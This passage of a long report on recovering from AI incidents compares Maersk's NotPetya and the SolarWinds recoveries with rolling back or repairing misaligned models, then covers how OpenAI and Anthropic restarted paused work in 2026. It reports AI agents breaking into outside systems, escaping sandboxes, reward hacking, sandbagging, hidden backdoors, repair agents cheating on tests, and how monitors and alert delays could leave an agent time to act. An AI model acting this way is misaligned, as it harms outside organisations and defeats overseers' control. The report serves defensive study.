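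One in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline before NotPetya arrived. The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data to Britain, where Maersk was running the recovery. Greenberg writes that nobody on the Ghanaian staff had a British visa, so an employee flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague, who took it to London.

Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. He said staff handled bookings by hand during that time and volumes fell by only about 20 per cent. Greenberg describes a slower recovery, in which most employees waited nearly two weeks for a working computer and some of the technical staff worked on the rebuild for close to two months. Maersk put the cost at between 250 and 300 million dollars.

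In disaster-planning terms, Maersk's recovery point was about a week at worst, which is good for a company that had lost almost everything. Maersk managed this by accident, because the copy in Ghana happened to be disconnected. A company can arrange the same protection deliberately by keeping one copy of its most important servers offline and updating it on a schedule, although that copy will always be slightly out of date.

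Maersk also had the advantage that NotPetya's damage was obvious. Staff could date its start to within hours, so they could treat older backups as sound. Nobody was trying to get back in, so once the rebuilt machines could resist NotPetya, the remaining work was mainly labour.

### SolarWinds: an intruder who wants to stay

The SolarWinds intruders were spying, so they had reason to stay hidden. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and governments use to manage their networks. In early 2020 the intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, inserted code into Orion's official updates. About 18,000 customers installed an affected version. The intruders went further into the networks of only a small number of these customers, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to a White House count in February 2021. The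 security company FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020 after finding the intruders in its own network.

This undermined two of the usual recovery steps. It was hard to date the last known good state, because the intruders had been active for most of a year and had erased many of their traces. SolarWinds was also no longer a clean source of software, since the malicious code had come from the company itself with a valid digital signature. An agency that wiped its Orion server and reinstalled the latest official version could have let the intruder back in.

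On 13 December 2020, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Emergency Directive 21-01, which told federal agencies to disconnect or power down affected Orion servers immediately. Agencies with the necessary skills had to copy the servers' memory and disks first, because switching off a computer wipes its memory. Agencies could not reconnect the servers until CISA allowed it. They also had to treat every machine that Orion had been monitoring as compromised.

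Evicting the spies from the rest of the network took longer to plan. CISA sorted networks by how far the intruders had gone, and in May 2021 it published eviction guidance for the worst affected. The guidance has three phases. First, an affected agency investigates quietly and prepares for the eviction. It then cuts the network off from the internet for three to five days while it rebuilds systems and replaces credentials. Afterwards, it checks that the eviction worked and keeps monitoring the network. CISA warned that an agency that did only part of this would risk leaving the intruders inside undetected for a long time.

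Secrecy mattered in the first phase because the intruders were reading their victims' email, including that of security staff. CISA advised responders to discuss their plans over channels outside the compromised network. If the intruders had seen the eviction date, they could have planted a new backdoor on a machine that was not on the list.

They had also stolen signing keys from some networks, as the agents at Hugging Face did six years later, and could use the keys to pose as any employee, so changing every password would not have locked them out. Administrators even have to replace the master key for Windows logins twice, because the system still accepts the previous key after the first replacement.

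The agents that broke into Hugging Face were much easier to find than the SolarWinds spies. They repeated steps that had already worked, sent meaningless commands and left their keys exposed. But according to iTnews, the post-mortem predicts that agents will not stay this clumsy as models improve, or when skilled people direct them. An AI intruder as patient as the SolarWinds spies would call for CISA's approach. In that case, five months passed between discovery and eviction guidance, which is a long time for an intruder moving at the speed Hugging Face recorded, so responders would probably have to plan the eviction before an attack.

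### The arithmetic of a missed machine

All of these methods leave some chance of error on each machine, and the errors add up. Suppose a company has 10,000 machines, and each has a 0.01 per cent chance of being declared clean while still compromised. The chance that a given machine is fine is 0.9999. If the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are fine is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, or about 37 per cent. The chance that at least one is still compromised is therefore

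1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

Even if cleaning succeeds on 99.99 per cent of machines, a large network is more likely than not to contain a compromised machine afterwards. If each of *n* machines has a probability *p* of being missed, the chance that at least one remains compromised is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table gives this chance for three sizes of network, the largest being Maersk's servers and PCs combined.

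| Machines | Error rate 1 in 10,000 | Error rate 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 49,000 | 99% | 4.8% |

The error rate is the share of machines the intruder reached multiplied by the share of compromised machines that inspection misses. If each is 1 per cent, the error rate is 0.01 per cent. Better inspection lowers only the second share. Rebuilding a machine replaces the inspection error with the smaller risk that the image was bad or that someone skipped a step. This is the argument for Hugging Face's rule of rebuilding whenever there was doubt. The remaining risk then lies mostly with the machines nobody doubted, the two-thirds that Hugging Face did not rebuild.

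Independence is a strong assumption, because it means that a mistake on one machine doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely. In practice, one team uses the same tool and the same images on every machine, so a mistake can be repeated across them. In the extreme case, a single image with a 0.01 per cent chance of being bad goes onto all 10,000 machines. The chance that any machine stays compromised is then only 0.01 per cent, but if one does, all 10,000 do. The expected number of compromised machines is still one, the same as under independence.

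Shared errors also limit what careful work can achieve. If the company cut its error rate to one in a million, the 63 per cent would fall to 1 per cent. But if there were also a 5 per cent chance that its inspection tool can't detect anything in the intruder's hiding place, the overall risk would be about 6 per cent, and no amount of extra care with the same tool would reduce it much. A second tool that works on a different principle would help more.

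### When the intruder can copy itself

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) raises the question of how the incident differs from the Morris worm, a student's experiment that escaped onto the early internet in 1988. The Hugging Face incident was also an experiment that escaped, but the worm carried everything it needed. Each infected computer spread it to others, and machines that administrators had restarted caught it again until someone fixed the flaws it used. The agents at Hugging Face left small programs behind, some of which restarted themselves across eleven machines. But the model that directed the agents never left OpenAI, so once it was off, those programs received no more instructions.

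With self-copying software, how fast each surviving copy spreads matters more than how many copies survive. Let *R* be the average number of new machines that each copy infects before responders find it. If *R* is 2, one missed machine leads to two more, then four, and the 14th round alone infects more than 10,000. If *R* is 0.5, the outbreak dies out, and the missed machine leads to an average of only one further infection in total. The 63 per cent in the example would be alarming if *R* were 2 but tolerable if it were 0.5.

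Responders can therefore succeed without finding every copy if they push *R* below one. They can do this by repairing the flaws the software uses, replacing the credentials it has stolen and dividing the network so that a copy in one part can't reach the rest. They should also keep rebuilt machines apart from those not yet rebuilt. A company that rebuilds 500 machines a day needs 20 days to rebuild 10,000, and if the network stays connected, the first ones will be exposed to infected machines for nearly three weeks.

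An AI model that could copy its own weights would be easier to find than a worm in one way, because a large model needs so much storage and so many specialised chips that responders could start with the places that have enough of both. It would be harder to find in other ways. A copy on a disconnected disk does nothing that a monitor could detect, but anyone who plugs the disk in can start the model again. The agents at Hugging Face rebuilt their tools each time they entered a new environment, so a search for known malicious files would miss much of what such a model wrote. A model that learned how the inspection worked could also hide in the same blind spot on every machine, which would make the assumption of independence completely false.

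The calculation also assumes that somebody has a list of the 10,000 machines. Maersk knew roughly what it owned. OpenAI had its own records of what its agents did, but it still took until late September to identify more than 100 organisations they had affected. If a model had been running on other people's computers, those records would have stopped when it left OpenAI's systems.

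## GPT-4o and the laboratory experiments: rolling back or repairing a model

Once the servers are clean, the developer still has to decide what to do with the model. It has five options, which it can combine. It can quarantine the model, locking away the weights so that nobody runs it, as OpenAI did with the research model behind the July incident. It can delete every copy, roll back to an earlier version, or retrain the model to try to remove the fault. It can also replace the model with a different one, which it may have to build from scratch.

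| Choice | Main costs | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | The service stops, and someone has to guard the weights | Whether it covers every copy and every derived model |
| Deletion | The developer loses the model and the best evidence about the fault | Whether copies exist elsewhere, and what caused the fault |
| Rollback | Users lose every improvement since the earlier version | Whether the earlier version has the same fault |
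| Retraining | Staff time, computing power and new tests, and other abilities may suffer | Whether the fault has gone or has only stopped showing |
| Replacement | Up to the full cost of training a new model, with a long wait | Whether the new model will acquire the same fault |

Quarantine is usually the sensible first step because it keeps the other choices open. Nobody can test a deleted model, so a developer that deletes first may never learn whether the fault came from the weights or from the instructions and software around them. But someone could steal the stored weights, and for a model that had nearly caused a catastrophe, that risk might outweigh anything researchers could still learn from it.

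### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the new version was sycophantic. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised almost any idea users proposed and even supported delusions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which the company recognised as a possible risk to mental health. The incident was very far from a loss of control, because the model only talked to users and OpenAI could change what they received at any time.

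The update began reaching users on Thursday 24 April and had reached everyone by the next day. OpenAI watched the feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, to limit the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday morning, and The Decoder (2025) reported that paying users would get it later that day. The faulty version was therefore in general use for three or four days.

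OpenAI could move this fast because it had a recent version to return to. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024 and trained each one separately, so the previous version still existed as its own model. People had been using that version until a few days earlier, which was good evidence that it would work. The recovery point, as disaster planners call it, was only one update back, so users lost little beyond some intended improvements, including better use of memory and fresher data.

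OpenAI knew that the earlier version of GPT-4o was less sycophantic than the new one, but it had not shown that the earlier version was free of the problem, so this was a last known good state only by comparison. OpenAI says its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet its release process had no specific test for it. Knowing that the earlier version was better was enough when the fault was flattery. If the fault were more dangerous, the developer would have to check the earlier version for it before restoring that version, as Model D's fictional developer insisted on doing.

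Before release, automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The company believes the problem came from a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. A developer that tries to repair a model by undoing a single suspicious change could easily miss a combined cause like this.

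OpenAI discovered the fault quickly because flattery shows up in ordinary conversation and millions of people were using the model. Retraining requires more judgement from a developer, who has to decide from its own tests whether the changed model is safe before those users see it.

### Fast repairs and a failed replication

Much of the research on repair concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples) on computer code with hidden security flaws, and the model also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Fine-tuning on bad advice has the same effect. One version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

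Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that this kind of misalignment was surprisingly easy to reverse. They started with a copy of GPT-4o that had become malicious after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent, a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5 per cent.

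The model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The health examples, which were unrelated to code, had apparently suppressed the general misalignment but left more of the insecure coding in place. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to normal by the end of the retraining. Wang and colleagues say that light retraining fixes this particular type of misalignment, but that their results do not extend to misaligned behaviour in general.

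*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested how durable such repairs are by training a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first the result looked even better than OpenAI's. Just 40 safe examples repaired the model, and it stayed well behaved through the second round of risky advice, as if the repair had made it immune.

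Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they shortened the safe answers to match, most of the apparent speed of the repair disappeared, and the repaired model went wrong again when they retrained it on bad advice. The model may have been responding partly to the length of the answers. They tested only one model and mainly one kind of advice, which is too little to overturn the earlier finding. But a developer could make the same mistake during a real repair, because its "good" examples would almost certainly differ from the bad ones in length, format or tone as well as content.

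Another approach leaves the weights alone and adjusts the model while it runs. Researchers can pick out patterns in a model's internal activity, called features, that correspond roughly to concepts or characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that strengthening a safety-related feature cut misaligned answers from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent in a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, and from 27.5 to 1.3 per cent in a Gemma model. Weakening harmful features also worked, although weakening some features that were very good at causing misalignment in one subject did not cure it in others. Such an adjustment suits a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because anyone who has the weights can leave the adjustment out and get the old behaviour back.

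### Faults that wait for a cue

A repaired model can pass its tests and still misbehave in situations that resemble the ones where it learned to. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a collection of recipes in which every recipe with fish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was safe. When fish recipes made up 20 per cent of the collection, the model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. It also gave harmless suggestions to a user who was bored on a road trip, but when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

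They then tried to repair models trained on insecure code by training them further on helpful, harmless conversation. After 10,000 of these examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Misaligned answers were ten times as frequent when the system prompt asked for the answer as Python code, which resembled the original bad training.

Though ten times higher, the rate of misaligned answers was still only 0.41 per cent. Betley and colleagues had found a rate of about 65 per cent when they gave an unrepaired GPT-4o prompts that resembled code, so the retraining probably removed most of the hidden fault along with the visible one. But a developer that ran only the standard questions would have seen no sign of what remained. The result was much worse when the insecure code was mixed into the good conversations from the start. With 20 per cent insecure code, GPT-4o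 looked fine on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time with the Python prompt.

The closest experiment to the July incident comes from Anthropic. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) studied models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks and had become misaligned more generally. As Dubiński and colleagues summarise it, ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment completely from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests of the models as agents. OpenAI's research model had also learned to cheat in training and did its damage as an agent, so a repair that its engineers checked only in conversation could have seemed complete while most of the danger remained.

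Anthropic has had more success with prevention. In inoculation prompting, developers add a line to the training material to present the bad behaviour as acceptable in that exercise, so that the model does not learn to behave that way elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues report that this reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and Anthropic has begun using it to train its products.

Dubiński and colleagues found that a prompt resembling the inoculation line can bring the unwanted behavior back. They inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler, but some did when the system prompt contained words similar to the inoculation line, even when it told them never to adopt unexpected characters. The method worked better when models trained on their own answers or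 on examples that included written reasoning, as Anthropic's do. The experiments were also much smaller than a real training run and used no reinforcement learning, so they cast doubt on Anthropic's method but don't refute it.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, had already raised the idea that safety training might hide a fault. They deliberately trained models to behave maliciously in response to a particular trigger, and the behaviour survived three kinds of safety training. One of these was adversarial training, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it not to. This may have made the models better at recognising the trigger. Those models were much weaker than today's, and nobody had planted anything in OpenAI's research model. But the later experiments show that triggers can also arise by accident, from a mixture of good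 and bad training data alone.

### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger. If engineers know the trigger, they can train the model to ignore it. After an incident they probably won't know it, so they need methods that remove backdoors nobody has identified.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to ignore one known trigger could also suppress backdoors they had not targeted, in three families of models. A defender could therefore plant a harmless backdoor and train it away, in the hope of also suppressing an unknown one.

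*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea on agents in 115 experiments with a small open model. The original backdoors made an agent take a harmful action, such as deleting a file or transferring money, when it met a cue such as a place name. Planting the defenders' own backdoor was enough to erase the original about 56 per cent of the time. In some of the other cases, the old cue now set off the defenders' action. After the defenders trained their own backdoor away, the original harmful action succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

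Backdoors were harder to remove when one model had several. The first step erased only about 36 per cent of them. Even when the defenders knew one of the original triggers and trained against it directly, 8 of the 60 measurements of the other backdoors still showed harmful actions at least 5 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the old trigger in the intermediate stages of processing in one model that had returned to behaving normally. These might be harmless, or they might help the model relearn the harmful behaviour in later training.

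A success rate near 90 per cent is impressive for a method that doesn't require knowing what the backdoor is, but poor for a system that could cause a catastrophe. The researchers had also planted these backdoors themselves by fine-tuning a small model, so they knew the triggers and could check whether the method had worked. A developer applying it after a real incident wouldn't know the triggers and would have to guess.

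*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) proposes editing the weights directly to remove the internal direction that carries the backdoor. Such an edit can also remove some of the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, so the method is designed to preserve the directions that carry refusal. The paper also concludes that existing defences have not removed backdoors consistently across models and kinds of attack.

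### Whether auditors can find what is left

A repair may leave faults in a model, so the developer needs a way to find them. Researchers test auditors by giving them models with planted faults, as Marks and colleagues did in 2025. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a difficult version of this test at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities during a test. One team prepared two models that sandbagged and three with odd but harmless habits that might look suspicious. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models.

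After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly labelled all three harmless ones as sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, fewer than the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin.

Yet removing the fault was easy. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, as long as the answer came from the same kind of task. If the auditors had trained all five models this way, they would have fixed both sandbaggers without identifying them. When a repair takes little effort and does no harm, a developer may therefore do better to apply it than to wait for a diagnosis. This method works for hidden abilities because a test question has a correct answer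 to train on, but it is much less clear what a single correct example of "not trying to escape" would be. Taylor and colleagues also warn that faults planted in this way may be easier to remove than ones that arise from a model's own goals.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured detection on a larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. When the agent could use only ordinary conversation, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The best additional tool, which used another model to generate varied openings for the suspect model to complete, raised this to 58.0 per cent.

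Success depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. The best tool led to the right answer more than 80 per cent of the time when the model had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It helped much less when the model had learned from examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all when those examples were combined with the stronger training against confession. A model that learned a bad behaviour by being rewarded for it is probably closer to the second case. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might find more.

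The ten guesses also flatter the result. A real auditor would have ten theories and no answer key.

Anthropic has since had the same difficulty with its own products. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, the company concludes that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe and that it could not identify a single root cause. It has added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. A test modelled on the incident should help catch a relapse of the same kind, but it does little to find unknown faults.

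### Automated repair

AI systems can now do much of the work of repairing a known fault. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that automatically reduced sycophancy and political bias in other models. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covered ten faults, including deception, reward hacking, power seeking and sycophancy.

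For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to two days. They read the literature, proposed ways of retraining a small open model and tried them, with about half an hour of training per attempt. They could see their scores on several tests but never the questions, and another test was hidden from them. In all ten cases, the method with the best scores also beat the unrepaired model on the hidden test. The methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of those the agents had experimented on.

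Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. The comparison is not quite fair, because the agents could revise their methods and the humans could not. In an emergency, the agents' speed may matter more than their margin over the humans. On the seven faults for which humans had proposed ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

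The repairs may have weakened the ability to follow instructions. Scores for this fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the margin was so wide that the check could miss a loss of up to about 11 to 13 points. Such a loss would be an annoyance in a chatbot, but it could create a new safety problem in an agent with access to important systems.

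In a trial closer to a real product, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to retrain an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of that model's safety training. The retraining used only about 2,400 examples, and the retrained model scored 65 per cent on an audit of all ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. This suggests that a developer might restore a damaged model to a reasonable standard in days. But Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive further reinforcement learning, which a developer would need to know before resuming training after a repair. Their method also requires a test for the fault, so it cannot repair a fault that nobody has described.

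They caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent had rerun the same model hoping for a luckier score. Staff under pressure to restore a service could easily do the same without thinking of it as cheating. Suppose a bad model has a 5 per cent chance of passing a restart test by luck. If the developer makes small changes that don't help and retests each time, the chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Staff should therefore either agree beforehand on a limit on attempts and record every failure, or save a final test that they use only once.

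### How a fault reaches the next model

Replacing a model may not eliminate its fault. Similar training can produce the fault again, and the new model can also learn it from material that the old model or an attacker left behind.

Developers often train models on the output of other models because it is cheaper than paying people to write examples. A filter can remove much of the output that is visibly bad, but the danger is harder to see when the output looks harmless. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud and colleagues, reports that language models can pass on behavioural traits through hidden signals in the data they generate. If so, reading every example and deleting the suspicious ones would not necessarily stop the fault from spreading. It is safer to exclude everything the suspect model produced.

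An attacker can use the same route. Huang and colleagues cite work by Boisvert and colleagues (2026) in which an attacker tampers with the information a "teacher" model sees while it produces training examples. A "student" model trained on those examples acquires a backdoor that leaks data. The teacher's own weights can be sound, so a developer that checked only the teacher would find nothing wrong.

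A small amount of bad data may be enough to compromise a model. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* cites a 2025 experiment by Souly and colleagues as evidence that an attacker can plant a backdoor with relatively few poisoned examples. Without an attacker, the proportion of bad data seems to matter more, but standard tests underestimate its effect. Wang and colleagues saw misaligned answers only once the share of bad training examples reached 25 to 75 per cent, depending on the subject, but a feature they associate with a "toxic persona" was already more active at 5 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues also found misaligned answers at 5 per cent when they used prompts resembling the bad examples.

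A model could also pass on a flaw through code. If it has worked as a programming agent, it may have written parts of the software that trains its successor, or the tests that the successor has to pass. A flaw in that code could remain after every copy of the model is deleted, and it could affect the successor without any hidden signals. For example, if a model can pass a test by cheating, training will reward the successor for cheating too. The developer would need people or a model from a different family to review the code, since a model with the same flaw might overlook it.

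Automated repair can add to the problem. About 74 per cent of the methods in the experiment by Chen and colleagues trained the faulty model partly on its own output. This worked for the faults they measured, and it does not require a better model to learn from. After a serious incident, though, some of the training data for the repair would come from the model under suspicion. In the trial with Claude Sonnet 5, one model prepared the training data for another, so an undetected fault in the first could have passed to the second.

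All of this is easier if the developer has recorded which model produced which data and code. Training data, like software, needs a last known good version to return to. Suppose a suspect model wrote 500,000 of the ten million examples in a training set. If each example is labelled with its source, the developer can discard the model's examples and lose 5 per cent of its data. Without labels, it has to discard everything collected since the model came into use, or accept that some of the model's output will be used to train its replacement.

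### What a developer could claim about a repaired model

After repairing a model, the developer can use tests to estimate an upper limit on how often the tested behaviour still occurs. If the model misbehaves at a rate *p*, the chance that it gives *n* clean answers out of *n* is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean answers, the developer could therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. On a service that handles a million requests a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean almost 1,000 bad answers daily.

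The claim covers only requests like those in the test. If a model misbehaves 22.3 per cent of the time when it meets a certain cue and never otherwise, and one test question in 1,000 contains the cue, the expected number of bad answers in a test of 800 is 800 × 0.001 × 0.223, or about 0.18. The model would give no bad answers about 84 per cent of the time. A test ten times larger would still miss the fault about one time in six. If no question contains the cue, a larger test doesn't help.

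A developer that kept records of the incident can do much better than chance, because it can base its test questions on the tasks and settings in which the model went wrong. It should also test the model in its intended role, since Anthropic's experiment showed that good behavior in conversation is weak evidence of good behavior as an agent.

An audit that finds nothing supports a weaker claim than it might seem to. Suppose that there is an even chance that a fault remains, and that the auditors would find it 58 per cent of the time, the best rate in *AuditBench*. If they never raise false alarms and report nothing, the chance that a fault remains is

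(0.5 × 0.42) / (0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5) ≈ 30 per cent.

The audit has reduced the risk from one in two to a little under one in three. Developers rarely know how good their auditors are, but they could estimate this by planting faults in a few models and mixing those models in with the ones the auditors examine. The share of planted faults the auditors find would be only a guide, since planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

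The developer could also say how the repaired model compares with the original on tests the repair team had not used, and which other abilities had become worse. It could not honestly claim that the fault was gone from the weights, because a model can pass the same tests and still have a fault that appears only in response to a particular cue. It also could not promise that the repair would last through further training. Each new round changes the weights, so the developer would have to repeat the tests.

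Engineers in dangerous industries make limited claims like this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If a developer had tested a repaired model thoroughly but only in conversation, it could make a reasonable case for bringing the model back as a chatbot without tools, but not yet for giving it a command line.

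## OpenAI and Anthropic, August to October 2026: restarting paused work

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Each company then had to decide when to restart. These were the first prominent restart decisions involving the most advanced AI models. They were much easier than the decisions that would follow a real loss of control. Both companies could switch their models off, and most of the paused work was research, so few customers lost a service.

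OpenAI had already restarted paused work on a smaller scale in July, with an internal model that could work on one task for a long time. OpenAI had found the model looking for ways around the limits of a sandbox, where earlier models would have stopped. Before returning the model to use, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which it had misbehaved, this time with new monitoring. The monitors caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be of low severity. Replaying old failures is a relevant test that takes little effort, but it can't cover failures that nobody has seen yet.

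### OpenAI's pause in August

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon opened a narrower, better-protected way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to extend its monitoring and red-team its research environments, attacking them to find weaknesses. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

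The Hugging Face incident was only one of the reasons for pausing work. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the July attack. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The company's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards for such a model while it is still in development. OpenAI therefore paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. This time the company had committed to a restart condition before it needed one, which it had not done before the restart of 7 July.

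Most of the new rules concern the environment a model runs in. Code written by a model must now run in a stronger sandbox. OpenAI also set up its networks so that an agent that breaks into one supporting service should not be able to reach the internet through it. It removed shared services like the server it had rebuilt in July.

Monitoring became compulsory for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. Simple detectors continuously check the model's internal activity. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

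If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, by contrast, staff traced an alarm to real misconduct and still advised that the run could continue. Fortune (2026) described the new pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI, people have to carry it out.

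OpenAI also aims to issue each alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something, so an agent could have about an hour before anyone stops it. At the agents' average pace on the busiest day of the Hugging Face attack, that is enough time for about 320 actions.

### The largest run, 28 August

OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer. It wanted to do smaller runs first, to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

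Starting small limits the harm if something goes wrong, though a small run can miss behaviour like the message boards.

OpenAI had by then built a test based on the July incident, and it presented the results as evidence for releasing Astra. The test gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment that also contained honeypots, which are tempting but forbidden targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, pursued them in 56 per cent of the tests. Astra never did and still solved some of the tasks legitimately. This is close to the test that the July restart had needed, though a model that recognised the trap would also pass.

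### Anthropic's phased return

On 30 July Anthropic had reported three incidents in which its models attacked real systems during security exercises. In a partner company's exercise, the models were told they had no internet access but had been left connected by mistake. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed. Anthropic found that each model had worked alone, with no goal beyond its exercise.

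Anthropic halted outside partners' security evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the combinations of tasks, tools and scoring programs in which its models train, for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out how far each kind of work had got by 31 August:

| Work | Condition for resuming | Position on 31 August |
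|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own security evaluations | A monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and stronger sandboxes for high-risk tests | Running |
| Partners' security evaluations | Partners commit to a set of safety practices | Running |
| Most reinforcement learning | A similar monitor, adapted for training | Running |
| Some high-risk training environments | Staff review them by hand | Paused |
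| Other high-risk training environments | Anthropic installs an updated monitor | Paused |

This is better than a single date for everything because the riskiest work waits longest and a delay in one part does not create pressure to rush the others. Before an evaluation, partners should lock the sandbox, have the model try to escape it under close supervision, and check that the task can be solved. They should also tell the model what it must not do instead of claiming it has no internet access, because a false claim of that kind may have led Claude to doubt that its targets were real.

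Anthropic had also carried out two smaller recoveries before the incidents. In February it noticed signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview. It went back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the training environments so that the model would not learn it again. Anthropic only had to go back three days because staff noticed the problem quickly.

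In April Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of those in use and had to re-certify each one it fixed before using it in training again. To measure how flawed environments affect a model, Anthropic later trained one on 80 environments in which it could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. The version from before that training did not misbehave to the same degree.

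The April freeze revealed that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which kept bad environments in training for longer. The same mistake could happen under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which also relies on staff to decide which alarms are false and gives them far less time.

### The escape of 20 September

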